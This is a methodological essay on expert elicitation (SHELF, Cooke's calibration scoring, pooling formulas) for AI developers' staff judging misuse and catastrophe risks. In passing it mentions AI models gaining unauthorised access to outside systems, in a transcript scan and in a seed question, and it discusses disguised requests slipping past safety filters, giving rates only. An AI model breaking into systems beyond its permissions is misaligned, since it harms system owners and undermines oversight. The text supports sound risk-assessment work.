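The evidence dossier is SHELF's main defence against availability bias. After the experts have added to the draft, the group reviews the final version at the start of the session and returns to the relevant parts before judging each quantity. When the experts later explain their figures, the facilitator asks them to cite evidence from the dossier where they can.

For a panel of developers' staff, the dossier should contain test results for the company's models, including unreleased ones, and reports of incidents and of safeguards that failed or were not running. It should also include outside evaluators' findings and public evidence on subjects staff know less about, such as past biological attacks.

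The organisers should give totals alongside striking cases. For example, Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins. Readers need both figures, because they may think such incidents common if they know only about the break-ins, or negligible if they know only how many transcripts were scanned. The dossier should also mention the fourth case, which the scan missed, since this affects how far anyone should trust the count.

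Confidential evidence is harder to handle, because SHELF depends on all the experts having the same dossier. If an outside biosecurity specialist isn't allowed to read a test report, employees can't use it to explain their figures, and the specialist has to take those figures on trust. Outsiders can sign confidentiality agreements, as METR's evaluators have in effect done by accepting companies' control over their publications. But even among employees, a company may have good reason to restrict some documents, such as a description of how someone defeated its biological filters.

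A workable rule is to include in the dossier only what every panel member may read. Where a document is too sensitive, the organisers can often summarise the relevant part, for example by giving the share of requests that got past a filter without saying how. If an essential document can't be summarised, they should choose a panel whose members can all read it. They can then publish a version of the dossier that lists the types of evidence they withheld, so that readers know roughly how much they can't check.

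The organisers could also put the same question to a panel of outsiders who have only the public dossier. A large difference between the two panels' answers might mean that the confidential evidence is important, although the panels would differ in other ways too.

A company that compiles its own dossier may leave out evidence that embarrasses it. Letting the experts add material partly guards against this, since an employee may know of an incident that the organisers have missed. Employees will be more willing to add evidence if they can do so anonymously.

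### The practice exercise and the record forms

Before the real elicitation begins, the experts learn what a median and quartiles are and work through a complete practice question. In a trial at Dstl in January 2011, four analysts estimated the road distance from Wembley Stadium in London to Old Trafford in Manchester. They said afterwards that they had struggled at first to understand the quartile questions, even though they were professional analysts.

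Written instructions alone may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a Delphi exercise with probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them. That failure led to an online course in making the judgements, which experts can now take before a SHELF session. This example doesn't show whether training also makes people's probabilities more accurate.

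Training should also explain the difference between uncertainty and variation, since Bojke and colleagues say experts may confuse the two. Suppose the quantity is the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter over the whole of 2027. The share may vary between 1% and 10% from week to week, but the yearly figure will be a single number. An employee who is sure that the yearly figure will be close to 4% should give quartiles close to 4%, however much the weekly figures vary.

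SHELF's forms record the steps of the elicitation and set their order. The facilitator fills in one SHELF 1 form for the whole session, listing the date and place, the names and expertise of everyone present, any conflicts of interest and the training they received. Each quantity then has its own SHELF 2 form, which starts with the definition and the evidence, moves on to the private judgements and ends with the final distribution.

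The experts' names appear on SHELF 1 but not beside their figures or arguments on SHELF 2. This hides who said what less well in a small panel from one company, since a colleague who reads a technical argument about filters can probably guess which of six named employees made it. The organisers could describe the participants' jobs only in general terms in any version of the forms they circulate.

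Everyone must agree on the definition before giving any figures, and the discussion sometimes exposes a problem with the plan itself. Dallow and colleagues describe a case at GSK in which an expert reviewing the evidence for a planned trial in children objected that the drug was unlikely to work in the patients the team had chosen. The group agreed that the trial needed patients whose illness was less well controlled, and the experts judged the drug's effect in those patients instead.

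The forms can change to suit the subject. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework's *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion*, a draft form for judging how many patients will survive, includes spaces to test the experts' judgements against scenarios and revise them before the group discussion. A panel on AI could use these to consider how its figures would change if another company's model leaked.

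### Plausible range, median and quartiles

Suppose that in June 2027 an outside evaluator will send a developer's newest model 1,000 disguised requests for help with biological weapons. The panel has to judge what percentage will get past the filters. The figures below are invented.

Each expert first writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that a result outside them would be very surprising. One employee chooses 0.5% and 20%. The facilitator asks her to imagine that the evaluator has reported 22%. If she thinks the evaluator must have made a mistake, she can keep her upper limit. If she can think of ways that 22% could be true, such as a new disguise spreading online or a filter that nobody had switched on, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, the limit is too low, and she raises it to 30%.

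The facilitator then finds the lowest and highest limits anyone in the group has given, and asks the experts whether their own ranges are wide enough. This step is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who begin with a best guess often stay too close to it. Bojke and colleagues also recommend asking for the two limits and the median separately, since people asked for an interval all at once tend to consider too few possibilities.

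The employee next gives her median, which is 4%. To check it, the facilitator can ask whether she would rather bet £10 on a result above 4% or below it. If she prefers one side, she should move the median towards that side until she has no preference.

The facilitator never suggests a number, so the employee's only anchors are her own. O'Hagan expects the two limits to pull the median in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. That is less reassuring for a lopsided quantity like this one, because the midpoint between 0.5% and 30% is about 15%, and an employee who drifted towards it would give far too high a median.

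To avoid confusing experts, Dstl suggests asking for the most likely value instead of the median. The two are close for a symmetrical distribution but can be very far apart for a lopsided one. Suppose an expert's median for the number of deaths in a biological attack is 10,000, with quartiles of 1,000 and 100,000. On a lognormal curve with those quartiles, the most likely value is less than one death.

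The employee then gives her quartiles, 2% and 8%. She should find four results equally likely: below 2%, between 2% and 4%, between 4% and 8%, and above 8%. The facilitator can check this by again offering her an imaginary £10 bet on any of the four. The facilitator can also ask whether she would rather bet on a result inside or outside the range from 2% to 8%. Her quartiles are too far apart if she much prefers the inside, and too close together if she prefers the outside.

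The experts do all this privately and in writing, so that nobody's figures can anchor anyone else's. The software then fits a curve to each expert's median and quartiles. It does not use the individual plausible ranges, although it may use the group's lowest and highest limits if the curve needs fixed ends. Setting an upper limit of 30% therefore made the employee think about bad results, but did not directly assign them any probability.

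This protects the result from limits people judge badly, but it can also lose something an employee knows. Suppose she thinks there is a 3% chance that the filters won't be running during the test, so that nearly every request will get through. A possibility that small hardly moves her median or quartiles. A lognormal curve with a median of 4% and quartiles of 2% and 8% gives only about a 0.1% chance that more than nine requests in ten get through. The facilitator should ask about a complete failure as a separate event, and then ask for the median and quartiles assuming the filters are running.

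### Tertiles and the dispute over roulette

SHELF offers two other ways to record a private judgement. In the tertile method, the expert gives a plausible range and a median, but divides the range into three equally likely parts instead of four. The employee's beliefs about the filters would put the dividing points at about 2.6% and 6.2%. These are closer to her median than her quartiles are, so the method relies even less on her judgement of unusual results.

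In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten equal intervals, called bins, and the expert distributes counters among them. An expert who puts three counters in one bin and one in another thinks the true value is three times as likely to fall in the first. Dstl suggests using 10 to 20 counters.

SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles over the roulette method, in which experts place counters in bins. Bins are categories, so the range-frequency compromise can lead people to spread their counters too evenly. O'Hagan adds that people are tempted to arrange the counters in a pleasing shape instead of thinking about the probabilities.

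Dallow and colleagues nevertheless prefer roulette, because GSK's experts find it easier. GSK began with quartiles, but some experts gave answers that produced U-shaped distributions, with most of the probability at the two ends. This happens when people think of quartiles as being near the limits of the range. When the experts reviewed the curves, they saw that the curves didn't match their beliefs. Training helped, but some of the distributions still failed to match what people thought.

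Many experts at GSK assumed that their counters had to form a symmetrical bell, because they remembered that curve from statistics courses. The facilitators now show experts lopsided examples during training.

Bojke and colleagues tested this dispute experimentally. They showed participants simulated results for an invented medical problem, so the researchers knew exactly what distribution the data supported. Counters in bins and quartile questions were equally accurate, and participants showed some preference for the counters. Experts in a real session draw on years of mixed experience instead of one set of simulated results, but for ordinary quantities the choice of method probably makes little difference to accuracy.

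Roulette has a further drawback for AI risk, where the upper end of the range is so important. With 20 counters, each one represents 5%, so an expert can't give any bin a probability of 1%. In the filter example, ten bins would each cover three percentage points. The top four, from 18% to 30%, should together hold about 5% of the employee's probability, or one counter. If she put a counter in each of the four to avoid leaving any empty, she would give that range a probability of 20%.

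Quartiles or tertiles are therefore the better choice for a panel of developers' staff. Engineers and researchers are less likely than GSK's doctors to be put off by them, and colleagues from policy or product teams can have a second practice question if they need one.

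## Calibration, training and the test against known answers

Once the experts have written down their medians and quartiles, the organisers need to judge how far to trust these estimates. They can check an estimate of next year's filter failures against the actual number when the year ends. But they may never learn whether a 2% probability of catastrophe was better than 0.2%, so they have to test the experts on other questions and hope that the results also apply to this one.

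### What calibration is

People are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, over many questions, a quarter of the true answers should fall into each of the four ranges defined by an expert's median and quartiles. Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so we can't say whether a single probability was well calibrated.

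Accuracy is different from calibration. It usually means the distance between a person's best estimate and the truth, as Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Suppose that 4.1% of dangerous requests get past a filter, and an employee gave a median of 4% with quartiles of 3.99% and 4.01%. That employee was very accurate, but anyone who always gives such narrow quartiles will be badly calibrated.

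A well-calibrated person can be uninformative. Someone who answers "50%" to a hundred yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out to be "yes", is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which ones those are. Informativeness is the degree to which a person concentrates probability on a few possibilities.

Finally, coherence means that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. An employee who gives an attack a 3% chance within one year and a 2% chance within two years is incoherent, because the longer period includes the shorter one. But coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Wright and colleagues compare them to the consistent but always wrong readings from a metre rule that is really 99 cm long.

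Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the answer coherent, but Wright and colleagues report a 1988 experiment in which probabilities calculated from parts were no better calibrated than probabilities people judged directly. The best reason for using steps is still that different people know about different steps.

### Scoring rules that reward honest answers

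A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 30% chance that an outside evaluator will find a serious flaw in the next model. If she says 30%, her expected penalty is:

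0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

Suppose an employee believes an event has a 30% probability, and her penalty is the squared error of her forecast. If she reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she says 10% to please her manager, it rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. Saying 50% would also give 0.25. Any figure other than 30% raises her expected penalty by the square of its distance from 30%.

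The rule must square the difference. If it used the plain difference, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%, so she would do best by denying any chance of a flaw.

The Brier score barely penalises understatement when probabilities are very low. An employee who believes 2% but says 0.1% raises her expected penalty by less than 2%. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, sets the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and the same understatement raises her expected penalty by about 42%. Organisers who want honest answers about unlikely events should therefore use the logarithmic score. Even then, it only works if the employee cares more about her score than about how her figure might affect the company.

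### Cooke's calibration score

Roger Cooke's method scores experts on seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) defines the calibration score as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored.

Each expert's percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into intervals. Let *p* be the share of true answers that should fall into an interval, and *s* the share that did. Then:

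I = Σ s ln(s / p)

The sum runs over all the intervals, and an empty interval adds zero. *I* is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. With *N* seed questions, the score is:

Calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2NI)

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable, commonly used to compare observed counts with expected ones. Its degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of intervals, because the shares must add up to one and the last share follows from the others. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

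Experts using Cooke's method usually give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which make four intervals with values of *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. SHELF's median and quartiles also make four intervals, each with a *p* of 0.25. Both cases have three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two employees each answer ten seed questions with a median and quartiles. For the first employee, the numbers of true answers in the four intervals, from lowest to highest, are 3, 2, 2 and 3:

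I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.25) = 0.020

2NI = 20 × 0.020 = 0.40, which gives a score of 0.94

For the second employee, the counts are 5, 1, 0 and 4:

I = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.443

2NI = 20 × 0.443 = 8.86, which gives a score of 0.03

Nine of the ten true answers fell outside the second employee's quartiles, when about five should have, which is a sign of overconfidence. Counts of 1, 5, 4 and 0 would also score 0.03, but they would mean the quartiles were too far apart, with nine answers inside them. The organisers therefore need to look at the counts as well as the score before they tell anyone how to improve.

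Hanea and Nane found that ten questions are also too few for the chi-squared curve to be a good approximation. Counting all the ways ten answers could fall into four equally likely intervals shows that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least as uneven as 5, 1, 0 and 4 about 7% of the time, not the 3% given by the curve. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions.

They also warn against reading much into the difference between two respectable scores. In their example, two experts answer ten questions identically except for four medians. The expert who gets those four medians exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. This happens because the formula counts a correct answer that equals the median in the interval below it, which makes the first expert's counts look lopsided.

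Very low scores are more meaningful, and they are common. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05 on questions related to their own work. Most employees of an AI developer would probably fail the same test, and failing would not mean that they were being dishonest.

Well-calibrated experts can still give distributions too wide to be informative, so Cooke also scores how concentrated each expert's distributions are. He multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight.

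### Training in the questions and training in calibration

SHELF's required training teaches experts what the questions mean. The evidence is mixed on whether training can also make people better calibrated.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested in 1980 whether training improves calibration. In their first experiment, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

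The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, had more encouraging results. It randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probability and forecasting. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were about 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, depending on the year. But the Brier score measures more than calibration, and the questions were about world politics and mostly had answers within months.

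In *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues reviewed the research on reducing bias. They found that warning people that their ranges tend to be too narrow has little effect, but that more thorough training sometimes works. A course that taught petroleum engineering students about biases and how to counter them reduced their overconfidence but not their anchoring. In another study, interactive training reduced anchoring among members of the public. Bojke and colleagues conclude that training has to explain what causes a bias and what to do about it, and that it can only help people who know the subject.

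They found much stronger support for repeated feedback. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are well calibrated about the weather, but this doesn't carry over to other subjects. Feedback only helps if people pay attention to it. Wright and colleagues describe a study of blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but judged the chances of particular hands no better than anyone else, apparently because they had no reason to keep track.

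Feedback can also mislead people when they act on their own forecasts. Wright and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. They tip badly, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. The opposite could happen at an AI developer if staff warn that people will misuse a model and the company strengthens its filters. The lack of misuse afterwards may then make a good warning look like a false alarm.

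Organisers could therefore give staff a set of practice questions with feedback on each answer, followed by a separate set without feedback for scoring. They shouldn't mix the two sets, because Cooke's score assumes that experts don't adjust their ranges as they go. Cooke wants experts who don't need to learn from the elicitation, but developers' staff have probably never had their probabilities scored, so it makes sense to let them learn first.

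### Whether calibration carries over to catastrophes

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on seed questions will do well on the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane think this is reasonable only if the two kinds of question are very similar. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

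A project on the virus XMRV shows that a test can miss the main problem. Some researchers had linked the virus to chronic fatigue syndrome, and Canadian health officials worried that it could spread through donated blood. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reports that leading specialists first answered 17 seed questions, two of which the organisers later dropped for ambiguous wording. The specialists then estimated how many people carried the virus, and their combined figure for the United States was 1 in 279, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500.

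Later research traced XMRV to contaminated laboratory samples and found no good evidence that it was infecting people. The seed questions had tested how well the specialists could put ranges on numbers, but could not have shown that the whole panel was starting from a false premise. AI researchers could share a false premise too, for example that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

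Wright and colleagues argue that people become well calibrated only in subjects where they can learn from experience, which requires relevant data, a reasonable model of how events come about, and feedback. On AI catastrophe, employees have some data, several competing models and no feedback. In such cases, Wright and colleagues say, an analyst can only make sure the judgements are coherent. That is right about the catastrophe itself, but it seems slightly too pessimistic for AI overall, since employees do get feedback on some of the steps towards a catastrophe, such as how often filters fail.

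Checking low probabilities against events would also take many cases. Suppose we want to show that some kind of disaster has less than a 1% chance of happening in each case. If the true chance were 1%, the probability of seeing no disasters in *n* independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299. We therefore need about 300 cases without a disaster to reject a rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 3,000 to reject a rate of 0.1%.

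If a case is one developer operating for one year, ten developers would need 30 years to produce 300 cases. Even 300 would not be enough, because developers use similar methods and their cases would not be independent. The models at the end of the period would also have little in common with those at the start. A few years without the event are therefore very weak evidence against one employee's estimate of 1%, and almost no evidence for a colleague's estimate of 0.1%.

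Telling good judges from slightly worse ones is hard even with ordinary questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Eight employees who each answered 15 seed questions would produce 120. A test of that size can identify people who are badly overconfident, but it can't rank the rest.

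### The Montserrat volcano

The best long record of experts judging a deadly hazard comes from the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano became active in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. Scientists had argued publicly during an earlier crisis on Guadeloupe, where the authorities evacuated people for months and no major eruption followed. To avoid another such dispute, the team on Montserrat used Cooke's method from the first weeks.

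Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, explains that the team had to write its seed questions in a hurry. The questions tested how well people reasoned about hazards rather than how much volcanology they knew. One asked what percentage of volcano deaths worldwide were caused by pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash). Another asked about the published cost of a well-known evacuation.

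More than 70 scientists and technicians worked on the volcano over the first decade, and nearly all took the test. When Aspinall combined calibration and informativeness into one score, the best was 48,000 times the worst. Working on the same volcano with the same instruments had evidently not made people equally good at judging uncertainty, and we should not expect colleagues at an AI company to be equally good at it either.

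The team then made forecasts for periods such as the next six months or year. In one forecast, it gave a 34% chance, with a range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be fresh lava. Aspinall scored 110 forecasts using the Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster with a simple reference such as how often the event usually happens. A score above zero means the forecaster did better than the reference. For example, if the reference has a Brier score of 0.16 and the forecaster has 0.04, the skill score is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.75.

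The team beat the reference in 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%), including 61 of the 75 that lives depended on (81%). It failed in some important life-threatening scenarios, which Aspinall takes as a sign that the scientists were being cautious.

This is good evidence that structured judgement can work on a dangerous and poorly understood subject, but it has limits. Aspinall had introduced the method on the island and was scoring his own project. Beating a simple reference is also a fairly weak test, and many of the 110 forecasts concerned the same volcano over neighbouring periods, so they were not all independent.

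The volcano erupted repeatedly, so the scientists could also find out within months whether they had been right. AI developers' staff lack such feedback. The scientists' forecasts could not affect the volcano, whereas a developer that takes a forecast of misuse seriously will try to prevent that misuse.

### The record of AI forecasters

Nobody has a record like Montserrat's for AI, but some forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

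Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

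A single surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times. Here both groups missed in the same direction four times. But all four misses happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. A panel of employees could make the same kind of mistake, and answering more questions about AI progress wouldn't cancel it out.

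The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, which is some support for asking people who know the field. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about clean technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

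Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter did not lean clearly towards high or low probabilities of catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute researchers therefore regard short-term accuracy as limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. If the same is true of developers' staff, choosing those who score best on seed questions would not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

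A newer survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had joined through social media or a newsletter, and although 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, most of those had done so for five years or less, so this was not a panel of senior experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

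They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

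Epoch AI thinks the biggest mistake about biological and similar risks was underestimating how much models could help people without specialist training. Some respondents had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on dangerous abilities. A developer's staff would have known more about both.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. The institute does not seem to have published scores for the panel's forecasts yet.

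### Seed questions for developers' staff

A good seed question for developers' staff should resemble the real question in subject and form. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions that can be checked soon after the session. Their second choice is questions about the past whose answers the experts have not seen, such as figures from an unpublished report. Either way, the experts should have to reason about several sources of uncertainty, as they would for the real question, rather than recall a fact.

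An expert's score can depend heavily on the form of the questions. In the study by Williams and colleagues, three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions, six in percentages and four as a number of people per 100,000. One specialist did so badly overall that Cooke's method gave them no weight. Without the four questions per 100,000, the same specialist would have had the most weight of the three. An employee who thinks easily in percentages could likewise have trouble with "one in 50,000".

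When staff are asked for the probability of a catastrophe, the seed questions should also be about the probabilities of events. But Hanea and Nane say that testing probabilities of events takes many more questions than testing percentiles. It is easier to test staff on quantities, and to use their judgement mainly for the steps towards a catastrophe that can be expressed as quantities.

For a panel that meets in early 2027, the organisers might ask for a median and quartiles for questions like these:

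- What percentage of 1,000 disguised requests for help with cyberattacks will get past the newest model's filters in an outside evaluator's next test?
- How many cases of a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system will a new scan of last quarter's transcripts find?
- For how many hours last quarter was at least one required safeguard not running?
- Of the last 50 safety problems that employees reported, what percentage did the company fix by its own deadline?
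- What will the newest model score on a particular cybersecurity benchmark when an independent group tests it?
- How many accounts will a rival developer say it has banned for misuse in its next report?
- How many laboratory-acquired infections will a particular health agency record next quarter?

The question about deadlines tests how well staff judge their own managers, which they should do better than outsiders. The questions about the rival developer and laboratory infections test whether staff recognise the limits of their knowledge. Someone who has never worked in public health but gives closely spaced quartiles for laboratory infections will probably also be overconfident about how a pandemic would develop.

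Employees can look up some of these answers and influence others. The organisers should supervise staff while they answer questions about the past, and keep the answers out of the evidence dossier. They should not use questions about filter failure rates to score the people who run the filters. A developer's own risk ratings make poor seed questions for its staff, because the company decides the answer. The company can also stop rating a risk, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it dropped persuasion from its list, which left the survey's forecasters without a result.

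Hanea and Nane advise testing the questions on one or two specialists, who then can't join the panel. A small company may find it hard to spare them, but ambiguous questions waste everyone's time, as they did in the XMRV project.

None of this tests the very low probabilities that a catastrophe question calls for. A company could test those by asking staff throughout the year about small mishaps they consider unlikely, such as a particular safeguard failing on a particular day. If it asked 25 different questions a month, it would have 300 answers within a year. If staff gave each mishap a 1% chance and were right, about three would happen. If none did, their figures were probably too high, and if seven or more did, they were probably too low.

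## Combining judgements by discussion or by formula

After several experts have each judged a quantity, someone has to turn their judgements into one distribution. In behavioural aggregation, which SHELF uses, the experts discuss the question and agree on a distribution. In mathematical aggregation, which Cooke's method uses, the organisers apply a formula to the separate judgements. Other protocols mix the two. The choice matters most when the experts disagree widely, as people often do about AI catastrophe.

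### Discussion and the rational impartial observer

The group stage of a SHELF session begins when the facilitator shows everyone's private judgements, usually as curves on one chart. Experts whose curves are far apart explain their reasoning, citing the evidence dossier where they can. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan advises facilitators to let discussion continue as long as it produces new ideas, to draw out quiet members and to stop anyone arguing aggressively. The facilitator writes the main points of agreement and dispute on a whiteboard, and the experts confirm that the summary is fair before it goes into the record.

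The experts then judge what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing their figures and hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator tells them that RIO would see some merit in every opinion, agree completely with none, and give more weight to the more persuasive arguments.

Agreeing on what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe differs from ordinary consensus because nobody has to change their own mind. O'Hagan assumes that the experts will still hold different beliefs afterwards. It also differs from a compromise, in which people settle on a figure between their own just to end the argument. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument does not become twice as valid because two people make it. Suppose five employees expect 1% of dangerous requests to get past a filter and a sixth expects 8%. The simple average is 2.2%. But if all five took their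 figure from the same internal test, and the sixth has seen a newer way of disguising requests that the test did not include, RIO might well settle on something closer to 8%.

If the facilitator asks for RIO's median at this stage, the experts tend to look at their own medians and negotiate. SHELF's guidance recommends a different kind of question to discourage this, and O'Hagan prefers to pick three values and ask for RIO's probability that the truth lies above or below each. In the filter example, the facilitator might ask for the probabilities that fewer than 2% of requests get through, that fewer than 3% do, and that more than 8% do. The facilitator tries to choose outer values that will get answers of 20% to 30%, and a middle value that will get about 40% or 60%, since 50% is too easy an answer. The same questions would have anchored the experts in the private round, but by now they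 have heard so many numbers that three more do little harm.

### "Whose probability distribution is this?"

If a probability is a person's degree of belief, a combined distribution should represent what somebody believes. O'Hagan argues that a distribution produced by a formula doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. One that a group reached by bargaining is hardly better, because it is unclear that the group believes anything. In SHELF, the distribution represents the beliefs of RIO, an imaginary person whose beliefs are what a decision-maker wants to learn by consulting several experts.

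When the organisers need to know whether two quantities are independent, they can ask the experts whether RIO would think so. If they combine the judgements by formula instead, there is no RIO to ask about, and they have to decide for themselves.

A defender of formulas could reply that a regulator makes a pooled distribution their own by adopting it. *Whose Judgement?*, a paper on elicitation in Bayesian analysis, suggests that whose uncertainty we should elicit may depend on whether the purpose is statistics, risk assessment or a decision. RIO also has a weakness, since the experts play the part themselves. A real outsider would probably allow for employees' stakes in the answer, and employees may not think to do so when playing RIO.

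### Detecting groupthink

Groupthink is the tendency of a group to discuss only ideas that all its members will find acceptable. In an elicitation, it produces an agreed distribution that is too narrow. A senior or forceful person, or two like-minded people together, may also dominate the discussion.

The facilitator can check for groupthink by comparing the group's judgement with the private ones. If the agreed distribution shows less uncertainty than the spread of the private judgements, and nothing in the discussion explains why, O'Hagan suspects groupthink. Suppose six employees' medians for the filter ranged from 2% to 9%, and they now say that RIO would be almost sure of a figure between 3% and 5%. The narrower range is reasonable if the employee at 9% had misread the question, but if everyone just got tired of arguing, the facilitator should ask them to think again.

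O'Hagan's own 2014 workshop on illness in Britain shows how this can go wrong. The group gave a probability of 0.2 that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned the figure, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody recorded those reasons. He concedes that a reader of the record will rightly wonder whether the judgement was sound.

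The check works only if the private judgements were reasonably independent. Colleagues at one AI company may have settled on a shared view after years of talking to each other and reading the same internal memos. Their curves would be close together before the session began, so the facilitator would see no suspicious narrowing. Much also depends on the facilitator's skill. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no study of how facilitators influence a group in this setting.

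### Two pooling formulas

The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions. If expert *i* has distribution *fᵢ*(θ) for the unknown quantity θ, and weight *wᵢ*, then:

f(θ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

The weights add up to one. The logarithmic pool multiplies the distributions instead:

f(θ) = k Π fᵢ(θ)^wᵢ

The constant *k* makes the total probability equal to one.

The two can give very different answers about rare events. Suppose one employee gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 20%, and they have equal weight. The linear pool is:

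(0.001 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1005, or about 10%

For the logarithmic pool, we multiply the probabilities of a catastrophe and take the square root, then do the same for the probabilities of no catastrophe, and rescale so that the two results add up to one:

√(0.001 × 0.2) = 0.0141

√(0.999 × 0.8) = 0.8940

0.0141 / (0.0141 + 0.8940) = 0.0156, or about 1.6%

The choice of formula alone changes the answer more than sixfold. Unequal weights spread the results further:

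| Weight of the employee who says 0.1% | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 7.7% |

The linear pool depends mostly on the higher figure. If the cautious employee said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the linear pool would still be 10%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.05%. If any expert says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others say. This is one reason Williams and colleagues chose the linear pool for their study.

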